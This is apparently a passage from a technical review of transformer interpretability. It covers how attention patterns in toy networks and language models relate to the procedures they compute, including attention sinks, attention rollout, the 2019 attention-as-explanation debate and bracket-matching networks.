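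**Copying.** If "kc = f" has already appeared, the network can answer "kc =" by copying f. Head 6 in the last layer appeared to do this, since it attended to the answer of the earlier fact. Todd and colleagues patched each head's output from a sequence where copying works into one where it doesn't. Patching this head raised the probability of the copied answer by 0.91 on average, and no other head had an effect above 0.08. If only the reversed fact "ck = f" was available, the same head attended to that, with a smaller average effect of 0.48.

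In some groups, kc and ck are different. When only the reversed fact was available in sequences from these groups, the head most strongly promoted the token it attended to 97 per cent of the time, but that token was the right answer only 32.5 per cent of the time. The head also promoted a false answer that the researchers planted in the prompt. These errors support the claim that the head copies, because a head that worked out the answer another way should not make them.

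**Recognising the identity.** Every group has an identity element, which leaves other elements unchanged, as 0 does in addition, so if e is the identity, the answer to "ep =" must be p. One head in the last layer raises the logits of both e and p. The copying head, which promotes attended tokens in another context, then attends to earlier facts that involve the identity and lowers the logit of e.

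To test this, Todd and colleagues took 5,000 sequences whose last fact did not involve the identity. Adding a particular vector to the last attention layer's output made the network output one of the two symbols in the question 99.2 per cent of the time. When they also inserted a false fact that made the left-hand symbol look like the identity, the network output the right-hand symbol 96.1 per cent of the time. The reverse experiment worked 79.6 per cent of the time.

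**Cancellation.** Combining one element with two different elements gives two different results. Suppose the prompt contains "bb = c", "bd = a" and "dc = b", and the question is "bc =". The first two facts have the same left-hand symbol as the question, b, which rules out c and a. The third has the same right-hand symbol, c, which rules out b. If the group's only members are a, b, c and d, the answer must be d.

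Two heads have attention patterns that fit this procedure. One puts an average of 74.4 per cent of its attention on the answers of facts that share the question's left-hand symbol, and the other favours the answers of facts that share the right-hand symbol. Both lower the logits of the answers they attend to. The heat maps alone wouldn't distinguish these heads from copying heads, as with the sorter whose two heads had similar attention patterns.

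For the causal test, the researchers learned a 16-dimensional part of the last attention layer's output that represents which symbols belong to the group. They swapped this part between two sequences, which should combine the members from one sequence with the eliminations from the other. The network gave the predicted answer 99.8 per cent of the time. This is somewhat weaker evidence than the figure suggests, because they had trained the choice of dimensions to produce this result. The test shows that the last attention layer has the information in a form that can be swapped, but the evidence for the roles of the two individual heads comes from observing what they attend to and write.

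A separate behavioural test supports this. The network was right at most half the time on quasigroups, which obey cancellation but need not be associative or have an identity. But it reached 100 per cent accuracy with about 50 facts on the quasigroup problems that cancellation alone can solve.

### Searching a graph, and information from the token with the least attention

In the algebra network, large attention weights led the researchers to the right facts, even when the head was suppressing those facts. Attention weights are not always as helpful in the graph-search networks of *Transformers Struggle to Learn to Search* (Saparov, Pawar and colleagues, 2024). Each input lists, in random order, the one-way links between up to 41 points, or vertices, and then gives a start and a goal. The network must name the next vertex on a path to the goal. The model has six layers with one head each,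 and no causal mask. It solved almost every problem when its training data included long searches and offered few shortcuts.

The proposed procedure runs from every vertex at once. Each vertex's token stores a set of vertices reachable from it, and at each layer it can attend to a vertex at the edge of that set and merge that vertex's set into its own. If vertex 1 stores everything within two steps, and a vertex two steps away does the same, merging them extends vertex 1's set to four steps, and the next layer can extend it to eight. The procedure can also run backwards, with each token storing the vertices that lead to it.

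With inputs of up to 128 tokens, each layer's attention table can have more than 16,000 weights. Saparov and colleagues tested these one at a time, setting each weight to zero and checking whether the logit of the network's answer fell. They also raised each weight to the largest value in its row, rescaled the row and checked again.

The second test was necessary because, at some layers, a token attended strongly to every token except one, and the information came from that one token. For example, suppose four tokens have the values (1, 0, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0, 0), (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 0, 1). If the attention weights are 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 and 0, the head outputs (1/3, 1/3, 1/3, 0), and the zero identifies the fourth token. A later component can use this zero as easily as a single large entry, even though the fourth token looks like the only irrelevant one on the heat map.

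An ordinary ablation would also miss it, because the fourth weight is already zero and setting it to zero changes nothing. With softmax, the weight would be very small instead of zero, and the result would be nearly the same. Raising the fourth weight to match the others makes every weight 1/4, so the output becomes (1/4, 1/4, 1/4, 1/4), which no longer singles out any token.

For each weight that mattered, the researchers changed vertex names and positions in the input to see what the attention score depended on. They then joined these dependencies into a graph of the computation. They counted an input as explained if an unbroken chain of merges led from each vertex on the correct path to the final prediction. Across 2,000 inputs, the method found the procedure in almost all of them for the trained models and did not find it in an untrained model.

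Many merges were smaller than they could have been. This helps explain why a model trained on searches of up to 12 steps solved searches of 13 and 14 steps but none longer. A network that always merged the largest available sets should have gone further. The analysis discarded attention operations that didn't fit the proposed scheme, so the model may also use other shortcuts, as Saparov and colleagues acknowledge. Changing one weight or input feature at a time is also a weaker test than swapping whole reachable sets and predicting the new answer.

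### A short window in place of a long memory

A hidden Markov model generates symbols from a hidden state. The state changes at random, and each state has its own probabilities of emitting each symbol. The best possible predictor keeps a running estimate of the hidden state, and this estimate can depend on the entire history of symbols. Dai, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs*, trained a small transformer on sequences from one such process with three states and three symbols. A model with one layer, one attention head and a 64-dimensional residual stream was enough for this task.

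Most of the attention fell on the last six tokens, which suggested that the network predicts from a short window of recent symbols and doesn't carry an estimate forward from the beginning. Dai and colleagues also fitted a linear map, or probe, to recover the recent symbols from the residual stream, and compared how useful it was for prediction before and after attention. They worked out the best linear predictor for a window of eight symbols, combined it with the probe, and compared the result with the network's learned output map, a 3 × 64 matrix.

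Attention greatly improved the predictions, and the two matrices were nearly identical. As the researchers lengthened the theoretical window, the mismatch shrank quickly and levelled off at a length of about six symbols, matching the attention pattern. The network also attended over a longer stretch when the researchers made the hidden state or its symbols less predictable.

A purely linear account leaves out what the MLP does. The best linear predictor gives each recent symbol a separate effect, while the best window-based predictor can treat every combination of symbols differently. The network's final outputs matched the window-based predictor almost perfectly, with a cosine similarity of about 1.0 (1 means the same direction), against about 0.97 for the linear predictor at longer windows. The residual stream just after attention was closer to the linear predictor than to the window-based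 one. So attention seems to gather the symbols, and the MLP seems to work out how they interact.

Dai and colleagues didn't intervene on this small network, so the causal evidence is thinner than in the other cases. Their work on a pretrained language model shows that a probe can find information that doesn't affect the output. In some early layers, a probe could accurately estimate the hidden state, but replacing the whole residual stream there failed to steer the prediction. The match with the output weights reduces this worry for the small network, because the network does use those weights, but changing one symbol's representation would have been a more direct test.

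### What happens when the correct pattern comes for free

The experiments above mostly test networks that have finished training, though Cabannes and colleagues and Todd and colleagues also tracked how theirs developed. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) focuses on how attention patterns form during training, using a task whose correct pattern is known. The input is 16 random bits. Each of the 16 output bits is the parity of three input bits, whose positions stay fixed throughout training. A one-layer transformer with eight heads therefore has to attend to the right three positions for each output bit.

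The loss stayed flat for long periods and then dropped suddenly. When Baherwani and colleagues separated the loss by output bit, they found that each drop came from the network learning one bit. During one drop, between training steps 2,500 and 3,000, two heads shifted from attending almost uniformly to attending to the correct positions for that bit. The network learned the bits in different orders and at different times depending on its starting weights.

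That timing alone can't show whether the attention pattern was holding learning back, so the researchers added a bonus to the attention scores of the correct positions in every head before softmax. In a harder version of the task, where each output depends on eight of the 16 bits, an ordinary model made almost no progress in 10,000 steps, but with the bonus, training converged in under 1,000. The same kind of help worked on a second task, in which each cell in a row of 512 takes its next value from a lookup table applied to itself and its two neighbours.

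So the correct attention pattern can cause fast learning on these tasks, and finding it is the main obstacle. But the pattern doesn't necessarily identify the procedure. In the first task, a model could attend to the same three bits to compute their parity or to check whether most of them are 1. In the second, the relevant window is the same three cells whichever lookup table applies. The rest of the network still had to learn what to do with the information, though it learned this quickly once the bonus was added to the attention scores.

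Baherwani and colleagues also tried the idea on Pythia, a family of small language models with saved copies from throughout training. They took attention patterns from the first copy that could complete a given prompt and inserted them into the copy just before it. Patching up to 16 heads recovered most of the improvement, even though the earlier copy kept its own value vectors and MLPs. They had picked the heads with the largest effect on that prompt, so the result shows that a few patterns can be enough to produce the ability, but it is weaker evidence of how many the later copy relies on. Their synthetic tasks involve only fixed positions, and patterns that depend on content, as in induction heads, may form differently.

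### What the successful cases share

The most convincing explanations predict a specific mistake. Removing an attention head would lower accuracy under many procedures, so a drop in accuracy does little to distinguish them. Far fewer procedures would copy a planted false answer, or attend to the wrong colour after position labels are swapped. Toy tasks make such predictions possible because researchers control the data and can write sequences that only one candidate procedure solves.

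In every case, the attention patterns mainly helped locate the relevant information. Identifying the operation performed on it required other evidence, such as the effect on the logits or what a replacement MLP could learn. In the graph-search study, even locating the information required interventions.

Each task also has a solution short enough for a person to write down, and the researchers usually had that solution in mind when they examined the network. This makes a correct explanation much easier to recognise, but it also makes it easier to stop looking after finding the expected parts. The algebra study guards against this by measuring what its list of procedures leaves out. On problems where copying was impossible, the five programs together scored 84.7 per cent, averaged over prompt lengths, and the network scored 87.3 per cent.

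## Does a high attention weight mean that a token mattered?

Large attention weights were a good guide to which tokens mattered in the algebra network but sometimes a poor one in the graph-search network. A token's effect also depends on what information the head moves from it and what later components do with that information.

### The weight and the value

The earlier head, with scores of 2, 0 and 0, gives its three tokens weights of 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. If their value vectors have lengths 0.1, 3 and 0, the weighted vectors that the head adds together have lengths of about 0.08, 0.32 and 0. The second token contributes about four times as much as the first, although the first is by far the darkest on the heat map.

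Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring this product instead of the weight. A head's output is a sum with one term per token:

output(i) = Σⱼ A(i, j) f(xⱼ), where f(x) = (xW_V + b_V) W_O

Here b_V is a constant vector that some models add to every value. The length of token j's term, ‖A(i, j) f(xⱼ)‖, measures the token's contribution.

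They applied it to BERT, a bidirectional language model from Google with 12 layers of 12 heads, using 992 pairs of paragraphs from Wikipedia. Earlier researchers had noticed that BERT puts a lot of attention on the separator, the marker between two passages, yet changing those weights hardly affected its predictions. With the new measure, they found that the separator's transformed vector f(x) tended to be short where its weight was large, which explains the small effect. The rank correlation was −0.69, compared with only −0.06 for ordinary words. Common words also had shorter vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such trend, so a heat map of the weights doesn't show that BERT reduces the contribution of common words in this way.

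Kobayashi and colleagues tested attention weights and contributions against word alignments made by people. They trained a German-to-English transformer and matched each English word with the German word that had the largest weight, then with the one that had the largest contribution. In the best layer, the error rate was 29.8 per cent using weights and 25.0 per cent using contributions. Averaged over all layers, the rates were 68.5 and 60.4 per cent, so in most layers neither measure matched the human alignments well.

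Length is still a crude measure because it ignores direction. Two long vectors can cancel each other, and a long vector may point in a direction that no later component uses. In the sorter whose two heads have similar attention patterns, one head raises a logit and the other lowers it, but they can't be distinguished by length alone. In a one-layer attention-only model, the OV table avoids this problem because its entries are signed.

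### Attention sinks

BERT's separator is an attention sink, a token that receives a large share of the attention regardless of the text. In current language models the sink is usually the first token, often a beginning-of-sequence marker. Barbero, Arroyo and colleagues (2025), in *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?*, counted the heads in Meta's Llama 3.1 models that gave the first token more than 80 per cent of their attention on average. These heads made up 46 per cent of all heads in the 8-billion-parameter model and 78 per cent in the 405-billion-parameter model.

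The usual explanation is that a head's attention weights must sum to 1, so when no token is relevant, the head attends to the sink. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head then adds almost nothing to the residual stream. Barbero and colleagues examined a first-layer head in Google's Gemma 7B that works this way. It attends sharply to the previous token if that token is an apostrophe, and otherwise attends to the beginning marker. The marker had the shortest value vector and the apostrophe the longest.

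Ran-Milo (2026), in *Attention Sinks Are Provably Necessary in Softmax Transformers*, proved that a softmax network must form an attention sink to solve one toy task. The input is a beginning marker followed by random vectors, one of which carries a trigger flag. At the trigger, the network must output the average of the vectors so far, excluding the marker, and at every other position it must output zero.

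In a one-layer network, attention to the marker has to approach 1 at every position except the trigger as the error shrinks. If ordinary tokens received a noticeable share of the attention at one of these positions, their value vectors would have to be near zero for the output there to be zero. But the network uses the same value vectors to compute the average at the trigger, so they can't be near zero. For deeper networks, the theorem guarantees only that attention to the marker approaches 1 in some layer at some position. Ran-Milo also constructed a network that needs no sink, by replacing softmax with a function that sets negative scores to zero and doesn't force the weights to sum to 1. Trained networks of both kinds behaved as predicted.

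As *Understanding the Failure Modes of Transformers* (2025) points out, the causal mask makes the first token a convenient sink. Every later position can attend to it, but it can attend only to itself, so the rest of the text never changes its vector. In *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*, Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) found that in Llama and Qwen models an early MLP typically writes very large values, sometimes in the thousands, into a few coordinates of the first position's residual stream. More than 98 per cent of the tokens in the vocabulary trigger this when they come first, but they rarely do so elsewhere.

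Before a head reads the vector, normalisation rescales it to a fixed length. For example, (3000, 1, −2, 0) and (3000, −2, 0, 1) differ in every coordinate but the first, yet both become (2, 0, 0, 0) to two decimal places when rescaled to length 2. Different first tokens therefore get almost the same key, and a head can learn queries that match that key on any text.

Enormous activations aren't essential to sinks, however. Sun and colleagues trained models with 7 billion parameters from scratch and changed one part of the design at a time. An extra normalisation step cut the largest activation from 3,818 to 520, but the proportion of heads with a sink barely moved, from 46.0 to 44.7 per cent. Adding a gate that scales each head's output up or down depending on the current token removed the sinks, with little effect on the quality of the predictions. This fits Ran-Milo's argument, since a head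 that can turn down its own output doesn't need to direct its attention to a sink. Providing a special learnable sink was less effective, as some heads in the model described in *MiniMax Sparse Attention* (2026) continued to use the first token.

A sink can matter a lot even if its value is nearly zero. If we delete the first token from the three-token example, the other two weights rise to 0.5 each, and the second token's contribution grows from 0.32 to 1.5. The first token added almost nothing to the output itself, but it limited the second token's effect. Setting the first token's value to zero but keeping its weight would change the output by only 0.08. A researcher would therefore reach opposite conclusions about whether the first token mattered, depending on which experiment they ran.

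Trained models show the same dependence. Barbero and colleagues changed a single word in a prompt to Gemma 7B, such as "greatest" to "best". The change spread much further through the other positions when they removed the beginning marker. They argue that sinks help by stopping information from mixing too quickly. They also trained a model with about 120 million parameters, always with the marker in first position. Its loss was 2.69 with the marker and 7.56 without it.

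Some sinks may also carry information. According to an analysis cited in *BOS Summary* (2026), the sink in models that process both images and text encodes global information that influences the output. A dark column over a marker may also not be a sink at all. In the parity networks of Cabannes and colleagues, the head that attended to the end marker was copying the marker's position.

### Mixed information in later layers

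Even a large attention weight on a long value vector identifies only a position. After the first layer, the vector at that position may include information that earlier heads moved there from other tokens.

Attention rollout, which Samira Abnar and Willem Zuidema proposed in 2020, is an attempt to trace attention back to the input tokens. For each layer, it averages the patterns of all the heads into one table A and then computes

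Ã = ½A + ½I

where the identity table I represents information that stays where it is in the residual stream. Multiplying these tables together, from the last layer back to the first, gives each input token's share of each final position.

Suppose a network has two layers with one head each. In the first layer, position 2 puts 0.8 of its attention on position 1 and 0.2 on itself, while position 3 attends only to itself. In the second layer, position 3 attends only to position 2. Rollout treats the vector at position 2 after the first layer as 0.4 from position 1 and 0.6 from position 2. It treats the final vector at position 3 as half its own earlier vector and half that of position 2. The shares of the three input tokens are therefore 0.2, 0.3 and 0.5, so position 1 gets a share even though position 3 never attended to it.

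The calculation makes the strong assumptions that all heads are equally important, all value vectors are equally long, and attention and the residual stream always contribute half each. It also ignores the MLPs. Since none of the numbers can be negative, it gives a head that suppresses a token's logit the same credit as one that raises it.

Attention sinks can make rollout badly misleading. If every position in a 12-layer network puts 80 per cent of its attention on a first token with a value vector near zero, each layer of rollout multiplies the other tokens' share of a later position by 0.6. After 12 layers that share is 0.6¹², or about 0.002, so rollout attributes 99.8 per cent of the final vector to a token that contributed almost nothing.

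Barbero and colleagues proved a result that involves a similar product of weights. They considered how much a small change to input token i can alter the final vector at position j, and showed that the effect is at most

Cᴸ Σ (ᾱ₁ ᾱ₂ … ᾱ_L)

The sum runs over every route from i to j through the L layers. Each ᾱ is the total weight that all the heads put on one step of the route, plus a term for staying in place, and C limits how much any layer can magnify a change. Because this is an upper bound, a large product means only that the token could have a strong influence. Like rollout, the bound holds the attention patterns fixed, so neither calculation captures a token's influence on where a later head attends, which is what the first layer of an induction circuit provides.

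For small attention-only models these approximations are mostly unnecessary. Path expansion gives the effect of each route on the logits, with the values included.

### A network that hardly needs its attention to vary

Stephen Casper, an AI safety researcher, trained a toy transformer on a secret rule for labelling pairs of integers 0 or 1, then challenged others to recover the rule and the network's mechanism. The researchers who took up the challenge saw no clear pattern in the attention maps, so they fixed each of the eight heads at its average attention pattern over all inputs. This lowered the network's accuracy only from 98.6 to 92.7 per cent.

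The network still needs attention, because it gives its answer at a third position, which always holds the same token, and the heads have to bring both numbers there. But it mostly doesn't need the weights to change from one input to the next. With the patterns fixed, the third position receives a blend of the two numbers' vectors in the same proportions every time. Two directions in that blend largely determine the answer. The network answers 1 when the blend is past a threshold in both directions, and the MLP computes this "and". The researchers found no equation for how much each number contributes to the two directions, so they concluded that the network had largely memorised the shapes on the input grid.

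Fixing the attention raised the error rate from 1.4 to 7.3 per cent. In a later analysis, another researcher traced most of the difference to one head, which gives more attention to the second number than the other heads do. The network gave its original answer on 92.9 per cent of inputs with all eight heads fixed, and on 97.1 per cent when that head could vary. The researcher thinks, but is not certain, that the network learned a coherent method for colouring each row of the grid. Most of the attention pattern is unimportant according to both analyses, but they differ on whether "memorised" is the right word for the rest.

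### The dispute of 2019

Fixing the attention weights was also one of the tests in a well-known dispute about whether attention explains a model's predictions. The dispute began with *Attention is not Explanation* (Jain and Wallace, 2019), which studied networks other than transformers, mainly bidirectional LSTMs. These recurrent networks read a text in both directions and produce a vector for each word. A single attention layer then takes a weighted average of the vectors, and a classifier uses the average to make a prediction.

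Jain and Wallace reasoned that if the weights explain a prediction, they should agree with other measures of a word's importance. They compared the weights with gradients, which measure how sensitive the output is to each word, and with the effect of deleting each word. On film reviews from IMDb, the rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, where 1 means identical rankings and 0 means no relationship. On newsgroup posts about baseball and hockey, it was about 0.1. When they replaced the LSTM with a simple encoder that processes each word separately, the correlation was about 0.65 on both datasets.

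They also expected different weights to lead to different predictions. For each text, they shuffled the weights 100 times and also searched for the most different set of weights that changed the output by no more than 0.01. The predictions often changed little in both tests. In one negative review, the original weights focused on "waste", but a different set that focused on "was" gave the same score. Medical notes from patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words in them strongly indicate the answer.

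Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, tested a narrower claim, that the weights show which of the attention layer's own inputs matter to the classifier after it. Again, none of the networks were transformers. They set the highest weight to zero, rescaled the rest and checked whether the predicted class changed, then did the same for a randomly chosen weight. Removing the highest weight usually changed the output probabilities more. But for their main group of models, neither removal changed the predicted class in 84 to 90 per cent of cases. One reason may be that the text repeated the same evidence.

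Removing several items at once gave stronger evidence. Serrano and Smith removed items from the highest attention weight down until the prediction changed, and compared this with ordering them by the gradient for each weight. In 10 of the 16 models whose encoders mix information between words, ordering by gradient changed the prediction with fewer removals for more than half the texts. In models without such an encoder, ordering by attention weight did about as well or better. Jain and Wallace's results with the simple encoder also suggest that attention weights are a worse guide to which words matter once the encoder has mixed information between them.

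Wiegreffe and Pinter (*Attention is not not Explanation*, 2019) accepted the correlation results but objected to the search for alternative weights, because Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text without checking that any trained network would produce them. The average IMDb review has 179 words, and the classifier reduces them to one number, so it's not surprising that many sets of weights give the same result.

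Wiegreffe and Pinter used the same kind of LSTM and first checked whether the tasks needed attention at all. On a set of news articles, a model with equal weights on every word had an F1 score of 0.960, against 0.964 with learned attention. (F1 combines precision and recall and has a maximum of 1.) There is little point in debating what the weights explain on such a task. On the diabetes notes, equal weights lowered the score from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained eight copies of the model from different random starting points. On notes from patients without diabetes, the attention varied widely even between these ordinary copies.

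Next they trained an adversary, a complete second network that had to match the first one's predictions while attending differently. It was possible, although the differences in attention were less extreme than those Jain and Wallace had found. Finally, they gave various sets of weights to a simple classifier that sees each word in isolation, to find out whether the weights contain useful information about the words. Its F1 scores were:

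| Source of the weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | Film-review sentences | IMDb reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Learned by the simple classifier | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Original LSTM | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
| Adversary | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

The original weights were not arbitrary, since they helped a different classifier more than the weights that classifier had learned for itself. The adversary's weights were much less useful, except on the anaemia notes. But a word can be informative without being the reason for the LSTM's prediction, so this test doesn't show which words the LSTM relied on.

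Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that the answer depends on what one wants from an explanation. A plausible explanation makes sense to a person, while a faithful one describes what the network did. Attention can still be a plausible explanation when alternative weights exist, but those alternatives count against treating a heat map as the only faithful one. Wiegreffe and Pinter agreed that their own adversarial models should make researchers cautious about doing so.

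It was never clear how far these results apply to transformers, which have many heads across many layers. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) notes that the debate mostly concerned simple LSTM classifiers with a single attention mechanism. *Attention, please! A survey of Neural Attention Models in Deep Learning* (2021) describes a later study that included self-attention, the kind transformers use, and found that the answer depended on the task. A more recent review, *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026), rejects both extremes. It treats attention maps as a good source of hypotheses, which researchers then have to test by intervening on the network.

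A one-layer toy transformer is more like the simple encoder in Jain and Wallace's experiments than like the LSTM, because its head reads each token before information from other tokens has been mixed in. Many toy tasks also have more than two possible answers, so different weights are less likely to produce the same output. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the original experiments, shuffling the weights had more effect on the most open-ended task, answering questions about news articles.

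## Do networks that solve the same task have the same attention patterns?

When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained copies of one classifier from different random starting points, the copies sometimes attended to quite different words. If transformers vary in the same way, researchers can't reliably recognise a procedure by its characteristic pattern. In *Transformers are uninterpretable with myopic methods*, Wen, Liu and colleagues (2023) studied this on bracket matching, a task whose characteristic pattern seemed to be known already.

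### The expected pattern

A Dyck language contains all correctly nested strings of brackets of one or more types. With two types, "{ }" is correct and "{ ( } )" is not. The depth at any point is the number of open brackets not yet closed, and Wen and colleagues limit how large it can get. The network reads the beginning of a string and predicts the next bracket. A new open bracket is legal unless the depth is at its limit, but at most one closing bracket is legal, the one that matches the last unclosed bracket, such as "}" after "{".

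A programmer would solve this with a stack, adding each open bracket to the top and removing it when its matching closing bracket arrives. The obvious equivalent in a transformer is a head that attends from each closing bracket to the open bracket now on top of the stack.

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, reported this stack-like pattern in two-layer transformers with four heads per layer. A network passed their test on a string if, at every closing bracket that left something unmatched, at least one second-layer head gave its highest weight to the correct open bracket. Networks given a start symbol before each string always passed at training lengths. Without the start symbol, the network for two bracket types almost never passed, even on strings of 40 to 50 brackets, where its predictions were nearly perfect. But it got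 only 14.5 per cent of strings with 76 to 100 brackets completely right, against 93.3 per cent for the network with the start symbol.

*Self-Attention Networks Can Process Bounded Hierarchical Languages* (Yao, Peng et al., 2021) shows how two layers can produce the pattern. The first head attends equally to all tokens so far, with a value of +1 for each open bracket and −1 for each closing one, so it outputs the depth divided by the number of tokens. The first MLP converts this into a code for the depth. The second head then attends to the most recent open bracket with the same depth as the current position. For example, after "{" the depth is 1, so the head attends to the last open bracket at depth 1, which is "{".

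### The balance condition

Wen and colleagues asked which attention patterns are possible in a network that predicts optimally on strings of any length. They considered two-layer transformers with a minimal first layer, whose output at each position depends only on the type and depth of the bracket there. They also assumed that layer normalisation rescales the second head's output before the residual stream is added, and that every bracket's value vector contributes.

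Their argument resembles the pumping lemma from the theory of formal languages. Compare the beginnings "(" and "{". The next closing bracket should be ")" after one and "}" after the other. Inserting more matched pairs, as in "{", changes neither answer. Suppose the head's weighted sum is v before the insertion and each inserted pair adds r. After n pairs, normalisation gives

(v + nr) / ‖v + nr‖

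As n grows, the normalised vector approaches r / ‖r‖, whatever v is. For example, let v be (1, 0) for one beginning and (0, 1) for the other, and let r be (0.1, 0.1). After 1,000 pairs, the normalised vectors are (0.711, 0.704) and (0.704, 0.711). The MLP that takes them as input is continuous, so with enough pairs the network makes nearly the same prediction in both cases, and at least one prediction is wrong. The network can avoid this only if r is zero, which means the two brackets in a matched pair must cancel each other.

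Write s(b, x) for the second head's score when a closing bracket b attends to a bracket x, and let o and p be an open bracket and its partner. Their contributions cancel if

exp(s(b, o)) v_o + exp(s(b, p)) v_p = 0

where v_o and v_p are their value vectors. These vectors don't depend on which bracket is attending, so the difference s(b, o) − s(b, p) must be the same for every closing bracket b that leaves something unmatched. If e stands for a first-layer output and M = W_Q W_Kᵀ, as before, then for any two such closing brackets b and b′,

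(e_b − e_b′) M (e_o − e_p)ᵀ = 0

This is the balance condition. If a closing bracket gives an open bracket twice as much attention as it gives that bracket's partner, all other closing brackets must do the same, and the partner's value vector must be −2 times the open bracket's. But the condition doesn't restrict how a head divides its attention between different pairs. In slides about the work, Wen and colleagues call it a very weak constraint on attention patterns.

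They also prove a converse. With suitable first-layer outputs, the right values and a large enough MLP, any scores that satisfy the condition allow perfect prediction. Their construction needs a six-layer MLP, while an ordinary transformer MLP has two layers. The converse also fails for the standard GPT layer, which adds the residual stream to the head's output before normalisation. After the matched pairs cancel, the few unmatched brackets contribute less to the average as the string gets longer, and the residual stream outweighs them.

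### Solving the task with uniform attention

Uniform attention satisfies the balance condition automatically, because when all scores are equal, every difference between them is zero. To see how such a network can match brackets, take the string "{ ( { }". Give each combination of type and depth its own direction in the value vectors, and give each closing bracket the opposite of its partner's vector:

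| Bracket | Value | Running sum |
|---|---|---|
| { | a | a |
| ( | b | a + b |
| { | c | a + b + c |
| } | −c | a + b |

The head averages the values, and normalisation cancels the division by the number of tokens. The result lists the unmatched brackets, with *a* for a curly bracket at depth 1 and *b* for a round bracket at depth 2. The current depth is 2, so the MLP uses that entry to predict ")". The attention pattern would be the same for any other string of this length.

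Wen and colleagues prove that two layers of uniform attention can handle strings of any length without position vectors, given a causal mask and a start token. Without the start token, the average would be the same for "(" and "( (". They also trained networks with every attention score fixed at zero, and these reached more than 99 per cent accuracy. Other researchers automatically recovered a bracket-counting program from a trained transformer, and it also uses uniform attention.

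A minimal first layer rules out an exactly stack-like pattern. In the strings "( ) { { }" and "{ } ( { }", the last bracket has the same type and depth, but a stack-like head would have to attend most to the curly open bracket at depth 1 in the first string and the round one in the second. A minimal first layer gives these brackets the same vectors in both strings, so their scores can't change. The network of Yao and colleagues avoids this problem by also storing positions. The theorem therefore shows that bracket matching doesn't require stack-like attention, but not how often a network that is free to learn the pattern will do so.

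### What trained networks do

Wen and colleagues trained two-layer, one-head transformers on strings of fewer than 28 brackets, with two bracket types and a maximum nesting depth of 4. All the networks predicted the final closing bracket with at least 97 per cent accuracy. Their second-layer attention typically didn't match the stack-like pattern, and it varied with the random starting weights, the learning rate and how the network encoded positions.

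They measured the variation between two networks by subtracting one attention table from the other, squaring each entry and adding up the results. On a string of 16 brackets, the average over 40 random starting points was:

| Network | Average variation |
|---|---|
| With position vectors | 2.20 |
| Without position vectors | 2.27 |
| Random attention patterns | 2.85 |
| Minimal first layer, fixed during training | 0.24 |

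The low figure for the minimal first layer suggests that much of the variation comes from differences in what the first layer passes on. When the researchers trained on unfinished strings, the variation rose to 11.92 with position vectors and 14.51 without them, but only to 0.34 with a minimal first layer. Some of the networks attended mainly to the current position and others mainly to the beginning of the string.

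These figures can exceed the random baseline because random rows spread their attention across many tokens, so they are fairly similar to each other. A single pair of rows that put all their attention on different tokens adds 2 to the difference. In three-layer networks for the same two-type language, the average difference was 0.07 in the first layer, 5.07 in the second and 24.06 in the third, compared with 3.33 for random patterns.

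The measure also counts rows where the head doesn't need to look up an earlier bracket. An open bracket already identifies its partner, and a closing bracket that leaves nothing unmatched has no earlier bracket to look up. The 16-bracket string has four nested pairs of one type followed by four nested pairs of the other, so only six of its rows need information about an earlier unmatched bracket. Differences in the other ten rows may be weak evidence of how the networks match brackets.

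Other researchers have found the stack-like pattern consistently. Sharma, Dawes and Raval (2026), in *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers*, also trained two-layer networks with one head per layer, but with 20 bracket types and a maximum depth of 10. Across random starting points, the second-layer head in their 64-dimensional networks put between 98 and 99.7 per cent of its attention on the last unmatched open bracket. On harder versions of the task, masking that connection lowered accuracy on widely separated pairs by about 97 percentage points, whereas masking a random connection lowered it by 1.4.

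So neither result holds for bracket networks in general. One possible reason for the difference is the number of bracket types. The uniform solution above uses a separate direction for each combination of type and depth, which means 8 directions for Wen and colleagues' language and 200 for Sharma and colleagues'. Only 64 directions can be at right angles to each other in 64 dimensions, so looking up a single bracket might be easier to learn than the uniform solution. The two studies also differ in training time and other settings, and neither tests this explanation.

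Even when most networks rely on the same connection, one may work differently. Sharma and colleagues trained four networks with the same architecture to make a verb agree with its subject even when other nouns came between them. Masking the connection from the verb to the subject reduced accuracy to chance in three of the networks but not in the fourth.

In networks with many heads, two copies may also learn similar heads in different places. *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* (2025) found that heads attending to the previous token appeared in small Pythia models after about 1,000 training steps whatever the random seed, but their positions in the network differed between seeds.

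Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, allowed for this by matching each head with the most similar head in the same layer of another copy. They trained up to 50 copies of each small GPT-style model. On a scale where 1 means identical patterns, the average similarity in one eight-layer model was 1.0 in the first layer but about 0.70 in the fifth. Weight decay, which discourages large weights during training, made the heads considerably more stable across copies. However, two heads that send most of their attention to the same sink would score highly even if the rest of their attention differed.

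### Balance and longer strings

The networks Wen and colleagues trained were much less accurate on strings of 400 to 500 brackets, about 16 times the training length. The balance condition could explain this, because a small leftover from each matched pair adds up over a long string.

They prove an approximate version of the condition for strings of length N. In a nearly optimal network, whatever a matched pair leaves behind must be smaller than a bound proportional to 1/N. But the theorem counts a network as nearly optimal only if it predicts accurately even on the rarest strings. With two bracket types, equal chances of opening and closing, and N = 40, the average loss would have to be below about 10⁻⁴⁸. Real networks don't come close to this, so the theorem can only suggest what to look for in them.

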